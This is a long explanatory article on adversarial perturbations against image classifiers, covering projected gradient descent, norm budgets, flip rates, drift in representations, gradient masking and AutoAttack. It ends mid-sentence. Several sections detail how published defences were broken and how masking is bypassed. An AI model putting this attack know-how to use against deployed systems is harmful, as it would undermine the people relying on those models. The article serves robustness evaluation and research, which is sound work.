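# Adversarial perturbations as a probe of model sensitivity: how projected gradient descent flips predictions, and how far its edits drift in meaning

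## What does it mean to probe a model with an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, found by optimisation, that changes the model's prediction. In the best-known examples, changing each pixel of a photograph by an amount too slight to notice makes an image classifier return a wrong label. Researchers use such edits both to attack models and to probe them, since a successful edit shows how small an input change can alter the output. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the input and moves it back into an allowed neighbourhood around the original whenever a step leaves it. The results depend heavily on how the size of a change is measured. An edit that is tiny in pixels can be large in the model's internal features, and it may barely affect a second model that was not used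 in the search.

### Scores, gradients and norms

A classifier assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Suppose a photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 0.5 for "fox". The classifier predicts "cat", and the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, is 0.9. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores are equal. An edit changes the prediction when it moves the input across that boundary.

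The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities (here about 70% for "cat", 28% for "dog" and 2% for "fox") and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is 0.36 if the animal is a cat and 1.26 if it is a dog. Training lowers the loss by following its gradient with respect to the model's weights. An adversarial search holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Each entry of this gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases, and one backward pass through the network computes all the entries.

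*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why tiny changes to an input can flip even a linear model's prediction. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m. Moving every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign then raises the score by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε at 4/255 (four of the 255 brightness steps) and an average weight of 0.001, the score moves by about 2.4, which exceeds the margin of 0.9 in the example.

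How large an edit is depends on the norm used to measure it. The table compares two edits to an image of that size, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Norm | What it measures | Shift every value by 4/255 | Turn a black 2 × 2 pixel square white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of values that change | 150,528 | 12 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 2,361 | 12 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 6.1 | 3.5 |
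| L∞ | largest single change | 0.016 | 1 |

The faint overall shift is about 64 times smaller than the other edit in L∞, but larger in every other norm. A perturbation budget (epsilon), the largest change a search may make, is therefore meaningless without a stated norm.

The same margin can correspond to different distances to the boundary in any of these norms, because scores can fall steeply or gently along the way. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distance by dividing the margin by the length of its gradient.

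An edit's drift in meaning can be measured in the representation space of an encoder. An encoder is a network, or most of one, that turns an input into a vector of numbers called the representation (or latent). A small final layer can then compute class scores from that vector. The latent divergence of an edit is the distance between the representations of the original and edited inputs in a specified encoder. Many papers instead report cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

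### A short history

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest edit in L2 that would produce a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, edits with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%, even though the digits were hardly readable. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD) to maximise the loss over a set of allowed perturbations, then trained networks on the resulting images. Against the strongest attacks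 in their tests, these networks kept 89% accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 46% on CIFAR10 (small photographs).

Those accuracies are dated, but the phenomenon persists in current systems. *SmoothShift* (2026) studies attacks on vision-language models, including Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, and finds that most of the perturbations weaken when the image is shifted sideways by a few pixels, with the overflow re-entering at the opposite edge. Shifting the image by exactly the width of the patches the model divides it into weakens them much less. The perturbations evidently depend on a precise alignment between pixels and patches, unlike changes to an image's content.

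### Attacking, measuring, explaining

One and the same edit can serve three purposes, with a different standard of success for each.

An attacker wants the model to err while the change to the input stays within a budget. The budget is a rough proxy for the requirement that a person not notice the change. Mądry and colleagues chose an L∞ limit to capture perceptual similarity and left better notions of similarity to future research.

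To measure sensitivity, how hard predictions are to flip under equal conditions matters more than any single flip. Gemou and colleagues tested linear classifiers over several frozen encoders, perturbing the encoders' representations rather than pixels. For every model on a given dataset, the search used the same step size, permitted radius and iteration limit. They recorded how often the prediction changed, how far the representation moved and how many steps it took. On MNIST, two models that differed by 0.01 in accuracy differed by 65 percentage points in how often the search succeeded. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed this gap, though the comparison assumes that a given radius means the same thing in both encoders' spaces, which is hard to guarantee.

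A counterfactual explanation is a small, meaningful change to an input that would have led the model to a different output. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, give the example of Alice, whose loan application a bank's model turns down. Learning that another $10,000 of income would have changed the outcome helps her, but advice to become ten years younger is useless, even if it would flip the prediction. An explanation should also change few features and keep the altered input close to real cases. An adversarial perturbation made of 150,528 tiny pixel changes can be an effective attack and a usable measurement without explaining anything. Yet searching for a counterfactual and searching for an adversarial perturbation are almost the same optimisation problem. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on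 Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that the choice of distance determines which kind of edit the search produces.

### What a flip rate leaves out

The usual headline number for all three purposes is the flip rate:

flip rate = (edits that change the prediction) / (edits attempted)

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, treat the flip rate as an initial check that a method can flip predictions at all. A flip rate needs a stated perturbation budget, because a search with a large enough budget can turn the image into a picture of another class.

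The flip rate does not measure how much the image changed. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) compares methods that edit photographs of faces to flip an age classifier's predictions. An older method, DiME, flips the prediction for 94.55% of the images, and the paper's own method does so for 96.15%. The average score on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, is 0.1689 for DiME and 0.0466 for the paper's method. By that measure, DiME changes the images more than three times as much, though the flip rates are nearly equal.

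A flip rate also doesn't distinguish edits that exploit something general from those that exploit one particular set of weights. To check this, Bender and colleagues distil a second model from the first, training it to reproduce the first model's behaviour from different random starting weights. The non-adversarial flip rate is the share of successful edits that also flip the second model's prediction. One of their test cases is a smile classifier trained on images in which a copyright tag correlates with smiling. DiME flipped the classifier's prediction on 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips carried over to the second model, or 11% of all attempts.

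A non-adversarial rate can mislead because it counts only the molecules a method flipped. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), which tests explanation methods on molecule classifiers, one method had a non-adversarial rate of 1.000 but flipped only 29.0% of the molecules. Another scored 0.966 and flipped 88.8%, so it produced non-adversarial flips in about 86% of all attempts, compared with 29% for the first. Changing only the classifier also moved one method's flip rate from 0.984 to 0.688, so a flip rate depends on both the search and the model, and does not transfer to the same search on another model.

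### One edited image in three spaces

Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, examined how pixel edits affect the attacked model and an unrelated one. They used ImageNet photographs to attack CLIP, an encoder trained to place images near matching captions. For each photograph, they picked a wrong class and took 20 gradient steps to move the image's representation closer to that of the wrong class's text, bringing the edit back within the budget after each step. They then scored the result with a ResNet-50 classifier that was not used in the search.

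At a budget of 4/255, no pixel value changes by more than four brightness steps, but the image moves far in CLIP's embedding space. Its average similarity to the wrong class's text is 0.43, not much below the 0.49 achieved with a budget sixteen times as large. The edit barely affects ResNet-50, which ranks the wrong class among its five highest scores for 0.3% of the images. Yang and Zhou also measured how much ResNet-50's score for the wrong class rose relative to other classes. The adversarial edit gives 0.17 on their scale, compared with about 5.4 for a half-and-half blend of the photograph and a real picture of that class.

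| Attacked encoder | Budget (L∞) | Similarity to the wrong class in the attacked encoder | Images with the wrong class in ResNet-50's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4/255 | 0.43 | 0.3% |
| CLIP | 16/255 | 0.48 | 1.0% |
| CLIP | 64/255 | 0.49 | 1.3% |
| TeCoA (adversarially trained CLIP) | 4/255 | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| TeCoA | 16/255 | 0.28 | 12.3% |
| TeCoA | 64/255 | 0.32 | 29.3% |

Running more PGD steps does not close the gap between the attacked encoder and other models. On a separate set of images at 16/255, going from 20 steps to 100 raised similarity inside CLIP from 0.48 to 0.57 but reduced the effect on ResNet-50 from 0.66 to 0.31. Attacking TeCoA instead of CLIP does help, since the edits score lower in the attacked encoder and much higher outside it, at least when the budget is large. The two encoders are off-the-shelf releases rather than a matched pair of training runs, so the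 comparison does not settle how much of the difference is due to adversarial training.

Adversarial edits can still affect outside models, even though ResNet-50 showed almost no response for the one chosen class. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used CLIP as the outside model, comparing its representations of clean images and images attacked to fool four other classifiers. The representations shifted consistently enough to build a detector on. For PGD edits at 8/255 against the classifier DeiT-Small, the detector ranked an attacked image above a clean one 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 77% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose changes tend to follow the edges already in the picture.

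A large distance between the original and perturbed images in an independent encoder may reflect the noise itself rather than new content. Some encoders are better suited to measuring changes in meaning than others. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning brings CLIP and the image encoder DINO closer to human judgements of which pictures look alike.

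### Two things called drift

The word "drift" can refer to two very different events. In one, the image looks the same but the model's features change. Sabour and colleagues designed a 2015 attack to cause this, which the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. The attack keeps an image within an L∞ limit of the original while pulling its internal activations towards those of a different image. When they converted the activations back into pictures, the pictures resembled the other image.

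Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) measured the effect in three networks in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. The features of adversarial images were 1.07 to 1.34 times as far from those of real images in their own class as the real images' features were from one another, and only 0.73 to 0.80 times the normal distance from the target class. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (Islam, Chacko and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a 12-layer vision transformer, where the representations of clean and perturbed images were very close together in the earliest layers and far apart in the last few.

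The other event is semantic drift, in which the visible content changes more than the flip required. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a classifier of blond hair in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. In the classifier's training data, blond hair correlates with being female and wearing heavy makeup, so an edit that takes the most direct path across the decision boundary can change gender and makeup along with the hair. When the prediction flips, the viewer cannot tell whether changing the hair alone would have been enough.

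Zaher and colleagues list two separate failures of counterfactual search, "adversarial collapse", in which the search makes too little visible change, and "semantic drift", in which it makes too much. The distance in the tested model's own features can be large in both cases, so measuring it does not distinguish them. Measuring a perceptual distance or counting the changed attributes can distinguish them, provided that the model used to measure them does not also react to the adversarial noise.

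## How does projected gradient descent find a small edit that flips the prediction?

Each PGD step approximates the loss as linear over short distances, and the best direction for the step follows from that approximation.

### A single step

Write x for the input, δ for the edit, L for the loss and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For a small edit,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

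where g · δ is the sum, over all input values, of each value's change times its gradient entry. Suppose the budget lets every value change by at most ε, which is an L∞ limit. Each term of the sum is largest when its value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, and no term gets in the way of another. The best edit is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the L1 norm of g. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. A pixel with a tiny gradient entry moves as far as a pixel with a huge one, since only the sign counts.

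An L2 budget instead limits the total length of the edit, and the best edit of that length points along the gradient: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this variant the "Fast Gradient L2" method. It concentrates the change in the pixels with the largest gradient entries.

For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, and one step raises the loss as much as the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits after one sign step with ε at 0.25. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction computed at the start can soon be out of date.

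### The full algorithm

PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step. Mądry and colleagues' L∞ version runs as follows, where x⁰ is the original input and α is the step size.

1. Start at a random allowed point, by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each value of x⁰.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current point and take the step x ← x + α · sign(g).
3. Project: if the step has left the allowed neighbourhood, move to the nearest point inside it.
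4. Repeat the step and the projection a fixed number of times, or until the prediction changes.

Projection is cheap for both common norms. The L∞ neighbourhood is a box, so each value goes back to the nearest end of its own interval:

xᵢ ← min(max(xᵢ, x⁰ᵢ − ε), x⁰ᵢ + ε)

The L2 neighbourhood is a ball, so an edit that is too long shrinks to length ε and keeps its direction:

if ‖x − x⁰‖₂ > ε, then x ← x⁰ + ε · (x − x⁰) / ‖x − x⁰‖₂

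The L2 version also changes the step to α · g / ‖g‖₂. Images also require clipping every pixel to the valid range from 0 to 1. Clipping can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, so the edit stays within the budget.

### An example with two features

For example, a classifier might take two input values, a and b, and compute the score 3a − b − 0.6. It predicts class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. At a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 the score is 0.4, so the prediction is A. The loss for class A rises as the score falls, so a sign step lowers a and raises b. The table shows PGD starting from the original input, with steps of 0.05 and an L∞ budget of 0.15.

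| Steps taken | a | b | Score | L∞ size of edit | L2 size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.212 |

The input reaches the decision boundary after two steps and crosses it on the third. A fourth step would move the input to (0.20, 0.40), and the projection would return it to (0.25, 0.35).

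The final edit has an L2 length of 0.212, but the nearest boundary point in L2, (0.28, 0.24), is only 0.126 from the original input. PGD overshoots partly because its third step carries the input past the boundary, and partly because the sign step moves b as far as a, although b affects the score only a third as much. In L∞, the point PGD reaches after two steps is 0.10 from the original and no boundary point is closer, while (0.28, 0.24) is 0.12 away. L2 steps of length 0.05 would bring the score to −0.07 after three steps, with an edit of length 0.15. PGD searches for any flip within its budget, while minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest edit that flips the prediction.

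With a budget of 0.08, the search would end at (0.32, 0.28), where the score is still 0.08. No flip exists within that budget, since the largest possible drop is 0.08 × 4 = 0.32. A failed search proves that no flip exists within the budget if the model is linear, but not if it is a deep network, because the search may have missed a flip by following a poor route.

### What the settings do to the result

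Starting PGD at a random point means the search doesn't depend on the gradient at one particular point, and repeating it from several starts covers more of the neighbourhood. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of ten images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, but the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the neighbourhood, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Repeated runs therefore reach a similar loss through different edits, so a drift measurement from one run describes only one of many edits that would have done about as well.

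**Steps and restarts.** Papers on attacks usually report robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after the search, which falls as the flip rate rises. The table gives Mądry and colleagues' results for their adversarially trained MNIST network, with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01.

| Search | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No edit | 98.8% |
| One sign step of 0.3 | 95.6% |
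| 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

Restarts can reveal flips that extra steps miss. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR10 model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. That test used only 1,000 images, so sampling error could explain some of the difference.

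**Step size.** If the steps are too small, the search runs out of iterations before it has moved the input far enough. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, which is enough to get from its original value to the edge of a 0.3 budget, but not from one edge to the other. If the steps are too large, the input jumps back and forth across the neighbourhood and skips the points where the loss is highest. The best size also depends on the budget, and *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tuned it separately for each ε.

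An untargeted search raises the loss for the current class and accepts any other class. It tends to end in whichever class is easiest to reach, which may be similar to the original. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. A targeted search picks a new class t and lowers the loss for it, with the step x ← x − α · sign(∇L(x, t)). Reaching one chosen class is harder than reaching any class, but trying several targets in turn can find flips that the untargeted search misses.

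The choice of class that the untargeted search moves away from also matters. Security tests use the true label, but if the model already misclassifies an image, raising the loss for that label may not change the prediction. A study of sensitivity should therefore either use the model's own prediction or leave out the images it gets wrong.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* checks for success at every step of every restart and counts an image as flipped if any check succeeds. Checking only the endpoint can miss an earlier flip. Stopping at the first flip gives a smaller edit than running to the last step, which pushes the loss higher and the input deeper into the new class. Two studies with the same flip rate can therefore report quite different latent divergences simply because their searches stopped at different times.

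Recording the step at which the prediction first changes gives more information without extra computation. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded this step for small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The searches took 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget.

| Training | No edit | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
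| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Under PGD with three restarts, the ordinary network misclassified all 10,000 test images. In the single-start runs, failures spiked right after the first step, so most of the remaining steps only increased the loss on images that had already flipped. PGD took more steps to flip predictions on the two adversarially trained networks.

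The two adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses (0.388 and 0.440) in searches at a budget of 0.1, as one would expect, since their robust accuracy at that budget differs by only 2.3 percentage points. Durgule also argues that the average loss is a poor guide to how hard a model is to flip, but bases this on comparing those losses with the 60-point gap in robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

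### Why small edits suffice in high dimension

The worst L∞ edit of size ε shifts a linear score with weights w by ε‖w‖₁, because every pixel's change moves the score in the same direction. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is only ε‖w‖₂.

With 150,528 weights of equal size, the worst edit shifts the score √150,528, or about 388, times as much as random noise of the same strength typically does. For the earlier photograph, which has a margin of 0.9, the worst edit shifts the score by 2.4, while random noise typically shifts it by 0.006. Someone who tested the photograph only with random noise would conclude that the classifier was extremely stable.

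The ratio depends on how evenly the weights are spread over the pixels. It is about 310 if the weights follow a bell curve, and 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero weight. In the two-feature example it is 4/3.16, or 1.26, so a random edit there does nearly as well as a chosen one. For L2 edits the ratio is √n for any weights, because a random direction in n dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction.

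Random noise is also a poor substitute for adversarial edits during training. Goodfellow and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by a sign step. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, whereas training on adversarial images reduced it to 17.9%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*Robustness of classifiers*, 2016) extended the comparison to nonlinear classifiers and to the range between random and adversarial noise. They pick m random directions in a d-dimensional input space and look for the smallest edit, in L2, that combines only those directions and flips the prediction. The edit is fully adversarial when m equals d and random noise when m is 1. For linear classifiers, they proved that the restricted edit is, with high probability, about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted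 one. If m is 1% of d, the edit therefore needs to be only about ten times as long.

The theorem carries over to a nonlinear classifier if the decision boundary is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's curvature at a point as one over the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The maximum curvature the theorem permits is proportional to m/d. For fully random noise on an image with 150,528 values, the ball's radius would have to be at least 750,000 times the input's distance from the boundary.

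In less extreme cases, their measurements agree closely with the formula. They tested LeNet and VGG networks, which are now old, on 1,000 images per network. For subspaces with a quarter down to a hundredth of the dimensions, the edits were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. They also built a perturbation entirely from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which flipped a prediction and left the picture indistinguishable from the original. So an adversarial edit can work even if only a small part of it follows the gradient.

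### Where the linear account falls short

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour in high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that both the score and the shift an edit causes in it can grow with the number of pixels, so the shift need not grow relative to the score.

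To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Flipping 99% of the digits took an L2 edit of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. The typical change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, so having 51 times as many pixels did not make the edits less visible. This shows that pixel count alone is not the cause. But enlarging a digit adds little independent detail, so the experiment leaves open what happens when the number of independent features grows.

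Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of images with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. Moving an image across the boundary turns its right half grey, and moving it further makes it look like a real member of the other class. Every flip therefore corresponds to a visible change of class, even though the classifier is linear and the input has 10,000 dimensions.

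Their alternative explanation is boundary tilting. Real images vary a lot in some directions of the input space and hardly at all in others. Suppose a flat boundary separates two classes well, and training tilts it towards a direction in which the data barely vary. Almost every real image stays on its original side, so accuracy hardly changes. But the boundary now lies close to the data, and a short edit in that direction crosses it.

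Tanay and Griffin give a numerical example in which the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points. By their formula for perfectly flat data, the same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to every point, but this does not show up in clean accuracy. In their experiments with linear classifiers, weak regularisation (a weak penalty on complex solutions) led to strong tilting, while strong regularisation moved the boundary towards the one midway between the class averages.

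Tilting explains why two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how small an edit can flip their predictions. This explanation is fully worked out only for linear classifiers, and it does not address whether the directions PGD finds in deep networks carry real information.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested directly whether networks are linear near an image. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they apply one linear formula in each region of the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every border between regions on the straight line from an image to the same image after a sign step. The line crossed many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction did. If the linear account held exactly, it would have stayed in one region. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line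 by more than 250% on average.

This result is compatible with the flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues reported, since a score can rise and fall unevenly along a path while the surface where two scores are equal barely bends. But it rules out using the initial gradient to predict how far the score will move. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear regions around images in adversarially trained networks. These networks are closer to linear but harder to flip, so being "too linear" cannot fully explain why a network is easy to flip. The size of the gradient relative to the margin matters more.

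### When the search misses a flip that exists

PGD can fail because no flip exists within the budget, or because one exists but the gradient doesn't lead to it. In the second case, called gradient masking, the model's predictions are still easy to change, but its gradients are useless for finding the edits that would change them. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can cause this.

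- An operation without a usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values, gives missing or wrong gradients. The remedy is to run the model unchanged in the forward direction and to replace the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the operation returns nearly the same image that it receives, the approximation can simply be "no change".
- Random resizing or random noise inside the model gives a different gradient each time. Averaging the gradients over many random draws recovers a useful direction.
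- A very long chain of computations can shrink the gradient to zero or make it explode. Rewriting the search in terms of a different variable can bypass the chain.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. With these remedies, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Their edits stayed within the budgets for which the defences' creators had claimed protection, so edits that small could already flip the predictions before the remedies were applied.

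Masking can also arise by accident, through the loss function. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the class scores. The correct class's weight is its probability minus 1, and every other class's weight is its probability. Multiplying the earlier scores for cat, dog and fox (4.1, 3.2 and 0.5) by 1,000 changes no prediction, but it widens the gap between cat and dog to 900, so the computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1 and the others to exactly 0. Every weight is then zero, so the whole gradient is zero and PGD stops changing the input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports almost this problem in a published CIFAR10 model. Dividing the model's scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

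Several checks can expose masking. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- a single step flips more predictions than many steps do;
- an attack without gradients beats one that uses them;
- an unlimited budget does not flip everything;
- random sampling finds flips that PGD misses;
- a larger budget does not raise the flip rate.

The budget checks rely on two facts. Every edit that a small budget allows is also allowed under a larger one, so the true flip rate can never fall as the budget grows. Once each pixel may change by the full range, the neighbourhood contains every possible image, including real images of other classes.

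Recent work shows that such checks still catch failures. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tests classifiers for marks on ballots. An iterative attack with a budget of 255/255 left one ResNet-20 network with a robust accuracy of 16%, when the true figure must be 0%. *Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress an image before classifying it. Under a 400-step search with a large budget, all of them except Hyperprior failed, and the paper attributes that exception to masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a method that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly every model, as expected, but it was stronger on one type of model, which revealed masking there.

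Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into a network. They argue that the five signs, which researchers had begun to treat as a sufficient test, do not cover every case of masking.

It also matters how a study applies the checks. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of quantum attention models, ran four checks on one example for each of 50 combinations of model and random seed, and all passed. One check required the loss to rise with the budget, but the reported curve carried over the best edits from smaller budgets, so it could not fall. In the separate PGD runs, the loss rose consistently in only 35 of 40 distinct cases.

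### AutoPGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoPGD to remove the settings that researchers most often get wrong. It keeps the gradient step and the projection but sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole neighbourhood, and adds some momentum from the previous move. With 100 iterations, it checks progress at fixed checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, AutoPGD halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size was not halved there. The search therefore moves from wide exploration to local refinement, and the number of iterations is the only setting left to choose.

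They also replaced the loss with their own difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores and reverses the sign. For the cat, dog and fox scores, it is −0.9/3.6, or −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change this value, so scaling can no longer make the gradient vanish.

Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step-size rule. Averaged over all the models tested, the best fixed-step PGD left a robust accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with DLR. AutoPGD lowered these figures to 54.0% and 48.5%.

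AutoAttack combines four searches and counts an image as flipped if any of them succeeds:

- AutoPGD with cross-entropy;
- AutoPGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed at nine classes in turn;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack;
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and uses no gradients at all.

The table shows why Croce and Hein wanted such different methods. It lists the robust accuracy of four CIFAR10 models at an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The first model is from Mądry et al., and the others are from defence papers by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

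| Model | No edit | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | AutoPGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, the three gradient searches agree to within half a percentage point. On the Pang model, a researcher who used only the cross-entropy loss would have reported a very stable classifier, even though a search with another loss flipped every prediction. On the Xiao model, FAB found nothing, and the search without gradients did best of the four. Disagreement between methods is a warning sign, and checking for it requires no further searches.

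AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 models from published defences. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The largest reduction was from 64% to 0%, for an MNIST model.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than a final one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* supports this view because AutoPGD with cross-entropy also failed to reduce the accuracy of its ResNet-20 networks to 0% with an unlimited budget, and the researchers had to refine the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends designing the search around the model being tested, because standard attacks use settings tuned on earlier models. It also suggests doubling the number of iterations to check that the flip rate has stopped rising.

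### What a failed search establishes

Finding a flipped prediction proves that a flip exists within the budget, but a search can miss flips that exist, even after a thousand attempts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out that gradient masking may make a search fail without removing any adversarial perturbations from the neighbourhood. The measured flip rate is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

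This affects comparisons between models more than it affects attacks. If PGD flips 90% of one model's predictions and 30% of another's, the second model may be less sensitive, or its gradients may be harder to follow. Using identical settings for both does not rule out the second explanation, since a step size or loss that works well on one model can fail on the other. The comparison becomes credible when several different search methods give similar results on each model, and more steps and restarts no longer change the flip rates.

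Only a mathematical proof can set an upper limit on the flip rate. Such proofs hold for specific inputs and a specific budget, and in 2019 they often required too much computation even for modestly sized networks. A proof also limits how many flips a search can have missed. One MNIST model in Croce and Hein's evaluation was proven to classify at least 93.32% of the test images correctly under any edit up to 0.3 in L∞. It still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so the attack can have missed flips on at most 0.64% of the images.

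## Why do a model's internal features move far when the input barely moves?

PGD's budget limits the change to the input, not the change to the model's internal features. The loss depends only on the class scores, and the projection constrains only pixel values, so an edit that moves the features 15 units counts as no worse than one that moves them 2 units if both stay within the pixel budget. In practice the features often move much further than the flip requires, partly because the search continues after the prediction has changed and partly because the edit also moves features that do not affect the flip.

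### The least movement a flip requires

In most classifiers the last layer is linear. It takes the representation h from the layer before it and computes each class's score as w · h plus a constant, with a separate weight vector w for each class. Suppose the model predicts class A with a margin of m over class B. If an edit moves the representation by Δh, the margin becomes

m − (w_B − w_A) · Δh

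The prediction can change to B only if the second term is at least as large as m. A movement of a given length lowers the margin most when it points along the difference vector, w_B − w_A. Any flip to B therefore requires

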